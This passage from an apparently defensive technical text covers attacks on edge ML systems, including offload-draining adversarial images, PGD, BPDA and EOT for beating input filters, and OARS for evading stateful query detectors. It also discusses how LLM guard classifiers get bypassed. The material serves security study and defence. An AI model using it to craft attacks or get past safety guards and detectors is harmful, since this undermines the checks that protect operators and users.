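The tenfold figure depends heavily on the set-up. The queue had 64 places, and 64 images at 27.4 milliseconds each take about 1.75 seconds, so the delay under attack is roughly the time it takes to work through a full queue. Varying the queue from 32 to 128 places gave ratios between 5.16 and 20.30. At 30 requests a second instead of 50, the ratio was only 1.60. Different arrival patterns gave ratios from 2.26 to 12.8. Gu and colleagues measured the models' running times on real hardware but simulated the queue, left out network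 delay, and had the server process one image at a time. Many real servers process images in batches, which would probably give them more spare capacity. The preprint also covers only one pair of models and one set of small images.

The load equation does not depend on those choices. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) gives evidence of the same weakness in chains of language models in which a cheap model passes hard questions to an expensive one. Its attack raised the token cost by up to 148.9 percent.

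### Limiting offloads with Bounded Escalation

One response would be to clean each image before the small model reads it, but all twelve transformations that Gu and colleagues tried failed against an attacker who had planned for them. Their own defence, Bounded Escalation, accepts that the gate can be fooled and limits the work that follows. It counts offloads instead of requests, so a client pays only when it uses the shared server. An offload goes through these stages:

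1. It needs a token from its source's bucket, which holds 5 and refills at 0.69 a second. An honest client in the study offloads about 0.46 times a second, so the refill rate leaves it 50 percent to spare.
2. If the client is unauthenticated, the offload may also need a token from a global bucket that all unauthenticated clients share. This bucket is optional. It holds 20 tokens and refills at 14.95 a second.
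3. The offload then needs a place in the queue. Authenticated clients can use all 64 places, but the server admits unauthenticated ones only while fewer than 32 are occupied.
4. Admitted offloads wait in two separate lines. The server always takes the next image from the authenticated line if there is one, though it finishes any image it has already started.
5. If any stage refuses the offload, the client receives the small model's answer, which the device had already computed.

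The fallback in the last step requires no extra computation and takes almost no time. The client gets an answer from the less accurate model.

To test the defence against a Sybil attack, Gu and colleagues split 25 attackers into 250 identities, each offloading once every ten seconds, so the total stayed at 25 offloads a second. Their individual buckets would have allowed about 172 offloads a second (250 × 0.69), almost five times the server's capacity. Of the 25 honest clients, 12 were authenticated and 13 were not. The latencies below include only offloads that the server accepted.

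| Controls in use | p99 latency, authenticated clients | p99 latency, all honest clients | Honest unauthenticated offloads refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Per-source buckets only | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Reserved places only | 886 ms | 878 ms | 1.9% |
| Priority only | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation without the global bucket | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
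| Bounded Escalation with the global bucket | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

Per-source buckets had almost no effect, as expected from the arithmetic. Reserved places halved the delay for authenticated clients, but they could still have about 32 other images ahead of them, a wait of about 877 milliseconds at 27.4 milliseconds per image. Giving authenticated clients priority solved the problem for them but shifted the delay to everyone else. Only the global bucket reduced the delay for both groups.

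The global bucket also refused more than half of the honest unauthenticated offloads. That figure follows almost directly from the settings. Honest unauthenticated clients attempted about 6 offloads a second and the attackers 25, and the bucket admitted about 15 of the 31 without distinguishing between the two groups. By the same arithmetic, if the 250 identities raised their total to 100 offloads a second, which their own buckets would allow, the server would remain fast, but the global bucket would refuse about 86 percent of the honest unauthenticated offloads.

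Gu and colleagues estimate that these refusals reduce accuracy over all honest clients from 89.7 percent without any defence to 85.5 percent with the global bucket. They calculated this from the two models' results on unaltered images rather than measuring it on a running system. Since authenticated clients lose almost nothing, the unauthenticated ones must lose about 8 points.

A much simpler design, with a global bucket for unauthenticated clients and one ordinary queue, does nearly as well if the global limit is suitable. In a separate set of shorter runs, it gave honest clients a p99 latency of 94 milliseconds, compared with 87 for the full version. It does much worse when the operator sets the limit too high. At 32 tokens a second, p99 latency for authenticated clients was 1,623 milliseconds with the ordinary queue and 76 with the full version. Priority and reserved places therefore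 help protect against a badly chosen limit, which is easy to set when nobody knows how large an attack will be.

Even without an attack, the full version refused about 1.25 percent of offloads. It cut p99 latency for authenticated clients from 166 to 91 milliseconds but raised it to 260 for unauthenticated ones.

For the warehouse, the sensible course is to give every tablet and the contractor's app its own certificate. The global bucket would then apply to few or no honest clients, so the operator could set it low. An attacker who stole a certificate or took over a tablet would still gain priority and access to the whole queue, a case Gu and colleagues did not test. The tablet's own bucket would limit it to 5 + 0.69 × 60, or about 46 offloads a minute, so authenticated clients need per-source buckets too.

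The fallback is also less safe for the warehouse's cameras than for its tablets. The accuracy estimate assumes that honest clients send unaltered images. If someone alters a camera's frames before they reach the small model and the offload is refused, the fallback returns the small model's answer to an altered image. In the preprint's main attack, only 28.8 percent of those answers were correct. The gateway should treat a refused camera offload as an uncertain result and stop the belt, even if the small model's answer is that the aisle is empty.

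## Filtering adversarial inputs before they reach the model

An input filter inspects or alters each input just before the model runs, either to reject adversarial examples or to make them harmless. Packet filters and quotas, by contrast, don't examine what a photograph contains. How well an input filter works depends on how attackers make their adversarial examples.

### Making an adversarial example

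Developers train a model by lowering its loss L(f(x), y), a number that grows as the output for input x moves away from the correct answer y. They do so by adjusting the model's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change to the image, ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value, and ε is the perturbation budget, often 8 levels out of 255. The usual way to solve this is projected gradient descent (PGD):

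1. Start from the original image plus a small random change.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows for every colour value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the valid range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2, typically a few dozen times.

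In symbols, each round computes x_{k+1} = Π(x_k + α·sign(∇L)), where Π is the projection.

The search can succeed in a few rounds. Gu and colleagues' GateDrain attack shrinks a small model's confidence margin so that the device offloads the image. They ran it for 40 rounds, but with a budget of 2 levels, one round raised offloading from 46.3 to 82.8 percent, and five rounds raised it to 99.8 percent.

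Such small changes work because there are so many of them. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the model's score were a weighted sum of these values, with weights all of size w. If the attacker moves each value by ε in the harmful direction, the score changes by 150,528·ε·w. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 388·ε·w (388 is roughly the square root of 150,528). Real networks are not weighted sums, but they show the same gap. In the GateDrain experiments, calculated changes of half a colour level made the device offload nearly every image. Random changes had to be 32 times as large, at 16 levels, to make it offload 90.9 percent.

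### Preparing the image offline and sending it once

PGD needs the model's gradients. A remote client normally can't obtain these, but the owner of an identical device can extract the model and calculate them. Developers often ship models in a compiled form that can't calculate gradients, but this offers little protection. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a 2024 tool that converted 92.6 percent of 244 compiled phone models back into a form that can calculate gradients. PGD attacks on the converted models succeeded 89.03 percent of the time, compared with 10.23 percent for ordinary black-box attacks.

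Attackers without an identical device can train or download a similar model and craft adversarial examples against it, because these examples often transfer, meaning they also fool other models. Transfer is less reliable than attacking the target model directly. When Gu and colleagues prepared images on a different small model, the target device offloaded about half of the images it would otherwise have processed itself, compared with 99.8 percent when they used the target's own weights.

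They also computed a single pattern that an attacker could add to any image. They tested it on images they had not used to compute it, and it worked on 67 percent of those the device would otherwise have kept. An attacker could prepare the pattern weeks in advance and add it to live video with almost no computation.

In either case the target receives only one request per attack, so the guard can't detect the attack from the source's quota or query history and has to rely on the image alone.

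### Checking format, size and range

The filter that needs the least computation checks that an input is valid before any complicated code processes it. For the contractor's photographs, the warehouse gateway could accept only JPEG and PNG files, confirm that each file's contents match its declared type, and limit file size and image dimensions.

The dimensions need a separate check because a small compressed file can decode into a very large image. A blank PNG of 12,000 by 12,000 pixels can take up less than a megabyte but needs 432 megabytes of memory once decoded. The guard can read the dimensions from the first few bytes of the file and reject it without decoding the rest.

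Some model servers accept raw arrays of numbers instead of image files. If the model expects values between 0 and 1, an attacker might send a value of 50, or one that is not a number. The guard should reject such arrays, because out-of-range values let the attacker exceed any perturbation budget and can produce nonsensical outputs. For a language model, the equivalent checks enforce a maximum prompt length and valid text encoding.

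These rules still apply when the attacker knows them, but they don't cover adversarial examples, because the projection step in PGD produces a valid image of ordinary size. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) says that latency attacks also often pass request-rate and payload-size filters.

### Transforming the image

Another approach is to alter every image slightly, in the hope of destroying a delicate adversarial pattern while keeping the objects recognisable. Common transformations include:

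- JPEG compression, which splits the image into small blocks and discards much of the fine detail in each.
- Bit-depth reduction, which rounds each colour value to one of a smaller set. With 5 bits, 32 values remain, about 8 levels apart.
- Median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it.
- Random noise, or resizing the image by a random amount and padding the edges.

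Rounding shows why filtering is less effective than it sounds. If an attacker changes a colour value by one level, rounding to 5 bits usually removes the change. But roughly one value in eight is close enough to a rounding boundary for the change to push it across, which moves the rounded value by about 8 levels. The attack then changes an eighth as many values by eight times as much, so the total change stays about the same on average.

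Gu and colleagues tested twelve transformation settings on 1,000 images. Strong JPEG compression worked best, but even against an attack not designed to evade the filter, it reduced offloading only from 99.9 to 85.6 percent. Random resizing left offloading at 91 to 93 percent, as did a combination of rounding and median smoothing.

An attacker who knows about the filter g can account for it by choosing δ to raise L(f(g(x + δ)), y). If the filter rounds values, a tiny change to a value usually leaves its rounded version the same, so the gradient through the filter is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The attacker can get around this by running the real filter to get the model's output, then calculating the gradient as if the filter had returned its input unchanged. This substitution is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It works because a filter that keeps the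 picture usable must return something close to its input.

An attacker facing a random filter doesn't know which noise or size the filter will use. Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles this by averaging the gradient over several random draws to find a change that works for most of them. Gu and colleagues averaged eight draws per round.

With these methods, they brought offloading back to at least 99.8 percent in all twelve settings. The transformations also reduced the small model's accuracy on ordinary images by up to 6.1 percentage points, from 73.1 percent, and raised normal offloading by up to 7.5 points. A filter meant to protect the shared server could therefore add to its load even when no one is attacking.

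GateDrain only has to lower a model's confidence, which may be easier than producing a particular wrong answer. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences against attacks that cause wrong answers in AI agents that work from images of web-shop pages. Under an attack that ignored the defence, accuracy was 40.0 percent with JPEG compression and 39.6 percent with random noise. An attack that took the defence into account cut these figures to 8.3 and 12.1 percent. The test used only 60 pages and allowed visible changes, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the drops are too large for chance to explain.

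### Comparing predictions before and after a transformation

A detector can use the same transformations without relying on them to repair the image. It runs the model on the original and on transformed copies, and flags the image if the predictions differ too much. In feature squeezing, the best-known version, the copies usually come from bit-depth reduction and smoothing. For prediction p(x) and transformations g₁ and g₂, the score is

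s(x) = max(‖p(x) − p(g₁(x))‖₁, ‖p(x) − p(g₂(x))‖₁)

Here ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute differences between the probabilities. The score ranges from 0, for identical predictions, to 2. The guard flags the image if s(x) exceeds a threshold T. The operator sets T by running the detector on legitimate images and choosing an acceptable false-positive rate.

Suppose a small classifier decides whether a photograph shows a person, a pallet or an empty aisle, and T is 0.5. The following invented probabilities, in that order, show three cases:

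| Image | Original | After rounding | After smoothing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a worker | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.88, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Adversarial example | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 | 1.40 |
| Adversarial example made with the detector in mind | 0.06, 0.06, 0.88 | 0.08, 0.07, 0.85 | 0.12, 0.08, 0.80 | 0.16 |

The model still gives the wrong answer for the first adversarial example after rounding, but with less confidence. Smoothing largely restores the correct answer, and the detector flags the difference between the predictions. For the second example, the attacker searched for a change that produces the same wrong answer on the original, rounded and smoothed images, and the three predictions agree almost as closely as they do for an unaltered photograph.

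This weakness has been known for almost a decade. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors of various kinds in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). He, Wei and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) that an adaptive attacker could defeat feature squeezing. Gu and colleagues' test is less relevant here because they used the combined rounding and smoothing to clean the image and did not compare predictions.

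Feature squeezing also takes a lot of computation for a small device because the model must run three times per image. Checking all 40 camera frames a second would take 120 model runs a second, and the warehouse gateway can manage only 50. The gateway could use its spare capacity to check only uploaded photographs, but it could then accept about three a second instead of ten. A threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate images would be tolerable for uploads but not for the cameras.

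### Purifying the image with a generative model

Purification replaces the simple transformation with a generative model trained on natural images. The guard uses it to produce an image similar to the input but without the adversarial pattern. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) traces the idea from earlier image generators to diffusion models, which now dominate. *Keep It Real* (2025) notes that compression methods designed to produce realistic images work in much the same way.

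A diffusion purifier adds enough random noise to an image to drown out the adversarial pattern, then removes noise step by step using a network trained to denoise ordinary images. If it adds too little noise, the pattern survives, but too much also erases real details, which on a safety camera could include a person at the far end of the aisle.

Running time has been the main obstacle at the edge. The purifier in *DBLP* (2025) takes 0.2 seconds per image, which the paper calls real-time. At that speed it can process five images a second, one-eighth of what the four warehouse cameras produce. *LightPure* (2024) reports real-time purification on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small board that a camera gateway might use. Its timing is an average over 1,000 images classified one at a time, and it excludes camera and network delays. An operator would still need to measure the speed with the detector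 running on the same board.

Attackers can also account for purifiers, but doing so takes more computation. An attack with 40 rounds and eight random draws per round needs 320 purifications for each image. At 0.2 seconds each, these would take just over a minute, not counting the gradient calculations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports 2.3 minutes per image for an attack whose changes survived purification. The changes also transferred to other purifiers, so an attacker might not need to know which one the guard uses. A few minutes per image would be too slow for attacking live video this way, but fast enough for preparing a single photograph offline.

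Purification's heavy computation also makes published results harder to trust, since researchers have to run it when they test a defence. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), for example, left one competing purifier out of its adaptive tests because each use required three diffusion passes. Calculating exact gradients through a long purification process also takes a lot of memory, so testers often approximate them. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks* warns that purifiers are particularly vulnerable when the attacker calculates the gradients accurately. A good score against an approximate attack may therefore overstate how well a purifier works.

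### Checking agreement across frames and sensors

A camera supplies context that a single uploaded photograph lacks. People don't vanish from the middle of an aisle, so if the detector finds a person in nine frames and nothing in the tenth, the gateway can assume that the person is still there. This comparison takes little extra computation because it uses boxes that the detector has already computed. If the gateway waits until the detector finds no one in three consecutive frames, the belt restarts 0.3 seconds later. The gateway should stop the belt after one detection but restart it only after several empty frames.

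Comparing consecutive frames works against an attack that succeeds only on some frames, but an attacker on the network path can alter all of them. A fixed pattern like the one in the GateDrain study could affect most frames in the same way, and the object-removal software that Hasan and colleagues built pastes in a background taken from the same video. If the attacker starts before a person walks into view, consecutive frames may all show an empty aisle.

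A second sensor gives more protection if it works on a different principle from the first. For example, a warehouse that monitors a conveyor with a camera could add a light barrier and wire it directly to the belt's stop circuit. Altering the video would not affect the barrier, so an attacker would have to defeat both sensors at the same moment. Two cameras that feed the same model give much weaker protection, since one pattern could fool the model on both.

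### Changing the model instead of the input

In adversarial training, developers repeatedly attack the model with PGD and teach it the right answers for the resulting images. In symbols, they choose the weights θ that minimise the average of

max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Adversarial training takes many times more computation than ordinary training because each step includes an attack. The finished model's size and speed are unchanged, which is a great advantage at the edge. According to a survey of microcontrollers cited by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, adversarial training is practical even on chips too weak for standard network encryption.

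The model also has no separate filter for an attacker to work around, and it has already been trained on attacks that use its own gradients. However, the protection is partial and applies mainly to the kind and size of change used in training. It stopped no attacks in Zhang and colleagues' twin-device experiments, which is a reason not to rely on it alone.

Certified robustness goes further and proves that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. In randomised smoothing, the most widely applicable method, the device classifies many copies of the image with different random noise and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the leading answer wins with probability p, no change with a length below

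R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can overturn the result, where p is at least one half and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32. But changing all 150,528 values of an image by 8 levels out of 255 produces a change of length 12.2, almost 40 times as large. The proof holds against any attacker, however well informed, but it covers only changes much smaller than those a typical PGD attack makes. The method is also slow, because classifying 100 noisy copies would occupy the warehouse gateway for two seconds per photograph, and a rigorous estimate of p often takes far more copies.

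### Screening prompts and answers on small devices

The corresponding filter for a language model is a smaller model that checks each prompt and either blocks it or passes it on. Many of these guard models also check the answer before the user sees it. Later guard models followed the design of *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a language model with 7 billion parameters trained to classify a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe, given a list of forbidden categories.

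A separate filter model can need as much memory as the model it protects. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) estimates that running two models takes twice the resources of running one. It instead trains a short sequence of numbers, placed before the user's text, that makes the main model behave more safely and adds less than 10 percent to its computation. However, this leaves no independent check if an attacker manipulates the main model.

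Developers have also made the guards smaller. In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) started with a 2.8-gigabyte guard. They removed a quarter of its layers, stored its weights in 4 bits each, and reduced its output vocabulary from about 128,000 word fragments to the 20 needed for a verdict. They then trained it to imitate a much larger guard. The result takes up 440 megabytes. On a phone's ordinary processor, it starts replying within 2.5 seconds and produces at least 30 word fragments a second.

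On Meta's internal English test, the compressed guard wrongly flagged 8.4 percent of harmless texts, slightly fewer than the version it was compressed from but twice as many as the guard with 8 billion parameters. At that rate, if hospital staff asked an on-site server 2,000 harmless questions a day, 168 would be wrongly refused. The rate was higher in some other languages, such as German, at 13.5 percent.

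Classifiers that don't generate text can be much faster than those that do. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, most of whom work for the technology company Quickium, trained several small models to imitate Llama Guard. They timed the models on a six-core desktop processor and tested them on 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones.

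| Classifier | Median time per prompt | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and letter statistics | 1.1 ms | 25.2% | – |
| MiniLM, 22 million parameters | 7.6 ms | 20.7% | – |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | 24.5 ms | 10.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 127.5 ms | 3.8% | 29.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | – | 4.8% | 26.4% |

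The time for Qwen2.5 comes from a compressed version, whose error rates may differ slightly. Many of the harmless prompts were designed to resemble harmful ones, so everyday use should cause fewer false alarms. It is more worrying that even the largest guard tested missed about a quarter of the harmful prompts.

Error rates also depend heavily on the test. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt filter that takes about 135 milliseconds on average across three phones. It judged 97.75 percent of prompts correctly on the team's own dataset. On two outside collections of harmful requests, it reduced unsafe answers by about 87 percent, leaving roughly one in eight. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) similarly describes ready-made guards as unreliable when operators move them between tasks. Operators should therefore measure false alarms on a few hundred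 real prompts before turning on automatic refusals.

None of these error rates was measured against an attacker trying to get past the guard itself. The LiteLMGuard tests included two known techniques for making a model ignore its rules, but both were designed to manipulate the main model. Fedorov and colleagues acknowledge that their guard may be open to adversarial attack. The independent evidence is discouraging, since the twelve language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues bypassed included classifiers of this kind. Checking the answer as well as the prompt makes an attack harder, because the answer must also pass the guard. But it delays the reply, and an attacker may be able to ask for the answer in a disguised form.

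Speed matters even more if the model can take actions. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) presents a guard for agents that operate a phone's apps. The guard checks each action before the agent carries it out. In a test of 110 tasks, it cut the number of fully successful attacks from 13 to 3, while completed tasks rose from 48 to 58. The median check took 4.7 seconds on a recent high-end phone chip, which would add more than a minute and a half to a task with 20 actions.

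Using two guards can reduce the delay. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) offers a model with 0.8 billion parameters for checking every request and one with 4 billion for difficult cases. An on-site server could run the smaller model itself and use the larger one only for prompts that the smaller one cannot classify with confidence. An attacker could then send many such prompts to tie up the larger model, so it needs its own quota, as offloading does.

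### Using a flag as evidence

A system can refuse outright any input that fails a format or size check, since a legitimate client has no reason to send a malformed one. The other filters stop some attackers, particularly those who reuse published adversarial images or prompts without adapting them, but a flag from one of these filters is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose one uploaded photograph in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 80 percent of hostile photographs and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Among a million uploads, it would flag 80 hostile photographs and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

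Several flags from the same source are much stronger evidence of an attack than a single flag. If false alarms were independent, the chance of five or more among 20 harmless photographs would be about 1 in 730,000. But they rarely are, because a scratched lens or an unusual product can trigger the detector repeatedly. The guard could respond to a cluster of flags by lowering the source's quota, returning labels without scores, and saving the images for review. It should not reveal to the client which images it flagged, because an attacker could use that to find one that passes.

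## Recognising an attack from a series of similar queries

An attacker who has neither a copy of the model nor a similar model to practise on has to develop an adversarial example by querying the target. This takes many queries, most of them slight variations on one picture. Stateful detection records past queries and compares each new one with them.

### Why the queries look alike

A black-box attacker can't calculate the gradient that projected gradient descent needs, but can estimate it. If the model returns scores, the attacker can use a score-based search:

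1. Send the current image x and work out the loss from the scores.
2. Send q copies of x, each with a small change of size μ in a different random direction u_i.
3. Estimate the gradient as g ≈ (1/qμ) Σ [L(x + μu_i) − L(x)]·u_i, which favours the directions that raised the loss.
4. Move x a short way along g and repeat.

The changes have to be small because a gradient describes the model's behaviour only close to x. The next round therefore starts from an image that has hardly changed.

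A decision-based search needs only the label. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that gets the label the attacker wants, such as a photograph of an empty aisle, and gradually makes it more like a photograph of a worker. It alternates small steps towards the worker photograph with sideways steps, and keeps a step only if the model still labels the image "empty aisle". HopSkipJump is faster because it finds a point on the boundary between the two labels by repeatedly halving the interval between the images, then estimates the best direction from many queries around that point.

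Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, ran six attacks on an undefended classifier of ordinary photographs.

| Attack | What the model returns | Attacker's goal | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Scores | Any wrong answer | 346 |
| SurFree | Label | Any wrong answer | 645 |
| Boundary | Label | Any wrong answer | 6,468 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | A chosen wrong answer | 13,237 |
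| NES | Scores | A chosen wrong answer | 14,324 |
| QEBA | Label | A chosen wrong answer | 15,425 |

A quota delays these attacks but does not prevent them. A token bucket with B = 20 and R = 2 would let 346 queries through in under three minutes and 15,425 in just over two hours.

### Comparing each query with its nearest neighbours

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a detector that keeps a separate history for each account. For every new query x, it does the following:

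1. An encoder, which is a small neural network, converts the image into a list of 256 numbers, E(x).
2. The detector finds the k = 50 earlier queries from the same account whose lists are closest to E(x).
3. It calculates the mean of these 50 distances.
4. If the mean is below a threshold T, it flags the query and clears the history, and the operator can block the account. Otherwise it adds the query to the history.

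Chen and colleagues set T so that the detector would flag 0.1 percent of the training images if they arrived as queries in random order. They trained the encoder on pairs of images to place an image close to a rotated, cropped or brightened copy of itself, and to keep different images at least a set distance apart. An attacker could evade a simpler comparison of raw pixels by shifting the picture slightly.

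On images of 32 by 32 pixels, the Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections. A label-only version of NES needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections. Both attacks triggered almost exactly one detection per 51 queries. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) explain in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* that this is the highest rate the design allows, because the detector must store 50 queries before it can check the next one.

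Both attacks still succeeded every time, because the attacker could continue from a new account after each detection. An attacker who knew about the detector needed fewer accounts. In query blinding, the attacker disguises each query, for instance by changing its brightness, hoping that the model will give the same answer while the encoder produces a distant list. The best disguise came from a neural network trained for the purpose. With it, NES succeeded 76 percent of the time and triggered 97 detections per success.

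An attacker could also avoid detection by changing accounts after every 50 queries. The Boundary Attack would then need about 295 accounts, but the warehouse has issued only a handful of certificates. Keeping a query history for each source may therefore work better on a closed edge system than on the public services researchers designed it for.

Chen and colleagues assume that the encoder stays secret, but anyone who owns an identical edge device may be able to extract it and use it offline to test ways of disguising queries.

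### Blacklight's shared table of hashes

Blacklight, described by Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) in *Blacklight*, keeps one history for all sources, so changing accounts doesn't help the attacker. It also replaces the distances with hashes. A hash function turns data into a short code that changes completely if any part of the data changes. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, give typical settings:

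1. Blacklight rounds each colour value into bins 50 levels wide.
2. It divides the rounded image into overlapping fragments of 20 values for tiny images, or 50 for larger ones.
3. It hashes every fragment and keeps 50 of the hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. It looks up these hashes in the shared table. If enough of them match the fingerprint of one earlier query, often half, it refuses the new query.

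Rounding keeps most of the fingerprint the same when an image changes slightly. If an attacker changes every colour value by one level, about one value in 50 moves into a different bin. A fragment of 20 values then has about a 67 percent chance (0.98²⁰) of staying the same, so about two-thirds of the hashes still match.

In Li, Shan and colleagues' tests, Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries and the Boundary Attack within 40 on average. Refusing every flagged query reduced the attacks' success rate to zero. A later detector, PIHA, also keeps a shared history, but it first blurs the image, then records how each block's colour compares with its neighbours'.

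Storing a day's history takes substantial memory on a small gateway. At the warehouse's limit of ten queries a second, the gateway would receive 864,000 a day. Chen and colleagues' lists take 512 bytes each, or 442 megabytes a day. Fifty full-length hashes per query take 1,600 bytes, or about 1.4 gigabytes a day, though the guard could reduce this to 346 megabytes by shortening each hash to 8 bytes.

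Blacklight saves time mainly in the search. A lookup takes about the same time however many queries the table holds, whereas a simple nearest-neighbour search slows down as the history grows. With five equally busy clients, the nearest-neighbour search would have to compare a new query with up to 172,800 earlier ones.

Creating the hashes also takes time. An image with 150,528 colour values has almost as many overlapping fragments. On a 128-core server, Li, Zhang and colleagues measured 14.51 milliseconds per photograph for their own detector and at least 3.39 times as long, or about 49 milliseconds, for Blacklight. The warehouse gateway's object detector needs 20 milliseconds per image, so Blacklight's check could take longer than running the model. Using fragments that don't overlap would cut the hashing about fiftyfold, but shifting the picture by one pixel could then change most of the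 hashes.

### Attacks that adjust to the detector

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can learn from a detector's refusals. Its method, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), is added to an existing attack. OARS first sends pairs of images that differ by varying amounts of random change, and narrows down the smallest change that the detector accepts. It then runs the attack with changes of about that size. Whenever the detector refuses a query, OARS draws another random change and tries again.

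The best OARS attacks raised the success rate against four detectors, including Blacklight, PIHA and the one by Chen and colleagues, from near zero to almost 100 percent. Li, Zhang and colleagues averaged results over more attacks and sets of images, and found success rates of 77.63 percent against Blacklight and 87.72 percent against PIHA.

This works because it alters most of the fragments. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) ran OARS against Blacklight on tiny images, and it settled on random changes of up to 6.5 levels to evade detection. These changes average 3.25 levels, which would leave only about a quarter of the 20-value fragments intact, well below half.

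Flagging queries at a lower similarity would catch more of these attacks but also more harmless queries. Hooda and colleagues analyse this trade-off with a simplified detector that flags a query if it rounds to the same values as an earlier one. For a single colour value, the detection rate D and the false-positive rate F satisfy

D ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(1/(2β)))·(1 − F)

where β is the spread of the attacker's changes, measured in bin widths, and Φ is the normal distribution function. With F at 1 percent, the detector can catch at most 95 percent of attack queries when β is 0.25, but 69 percent when β is 0.5 and 39 percent when β is 1. For a whole image, the published formula is too loose to rule out almost any detection rate, so the experiments are better evidence. Using up to a million images, Hooda and colleagues found that every gain in detection by Blacklight or PIHA brought more false positives,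 and that a wider spread made the trade-off worse.

A wider spread also gives the attacker a poorer estimate of the gradient, so each step makes less progress. The detector can therefore slow an attack even when it fails to flag it.

A more general version of the analysis shows that the trade-off also worsens when harmless queries resemble each other. This is likely in a warehouse, where staff photograph the same shelves from the same spots every day. An operator should set the threshold using photographs from the site, because a threshold that flags 0.1 percent of a varied training set could flag far more of the site's harmless queries.

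Li, Zhang and colleagues propose query provenance analysis, which looks for a pattern across many queries. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one if the two are more alike than most pairs of unrelated images. An attack's queries gradually form a large connected graph, while harmless queries mostly remain separate or form small groups. The detector adds up the similarities of all the links in each graph, so a long chain of moderately similar queries gets a high total even if no single pair would trigger Blacklight. A statistical test selects the graphs with unusually high totals, and a small neural network then examines their shape.

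This reduced the average success rate of OARS to 4.08 percent. The rate was much higher for two attacks on small images, 20 percent for Square and 18 percent for QEBA, because some attempts succeeded within ten queries. The graph method needed about 20 queries to detect an ordinary attack, compared with about five for Blacklight and PIHA. OARS predates the graph method and targets detectors that compare individual queries, so these results don't show how well the graph method would withstand an attack designed to evade it.

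### Cameras that repeat the same picture

A camera facing an empty aisle sends ten almost identical pictures a second, which looks like an attack to a similarity detector. Lee and colleagues gave Blacklight 100 sequences of successive camera stills. It flagged all 100 with its settings for small images and 96 with those for larger ones. After they adjusted the settings to reduce false alarms, Blacklight flagged no camera sequences, but it caught only 53 and 41 of 100 attack sequences, respectively.

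The easiest remedy is to exempt authenticated cameras from the check. An attacker searching for an adversarial example has to see the model's answers, and the gateway doesn't need to send any to a camera. The exemption carries some risk, because an intruder who controls a camera and can see the conveyor learns something each time the belt stops. It also doesn't help when a worker films a shelf and uploads the frames through the contractor's app, because the app receives answers.

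Query provenance analysis wrongly flagged only 0.23 percent of frames from online videos of faces, compared with 31.68 percent for Blacklight and 23.66 percent for PIHA. At the warehouse's 144,000 frames an hour, these rates would mean about 330 false alarms every hour for query provenance analysis, 45,600 for Blacklight and 34,100 for PIHA. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute their low rate to natural variation, such as changing camera angles, which scatters the frames into several groups. Frames from a fixed camera facing a still aisle vary much less, so the method's false alarm rate could be higher there.

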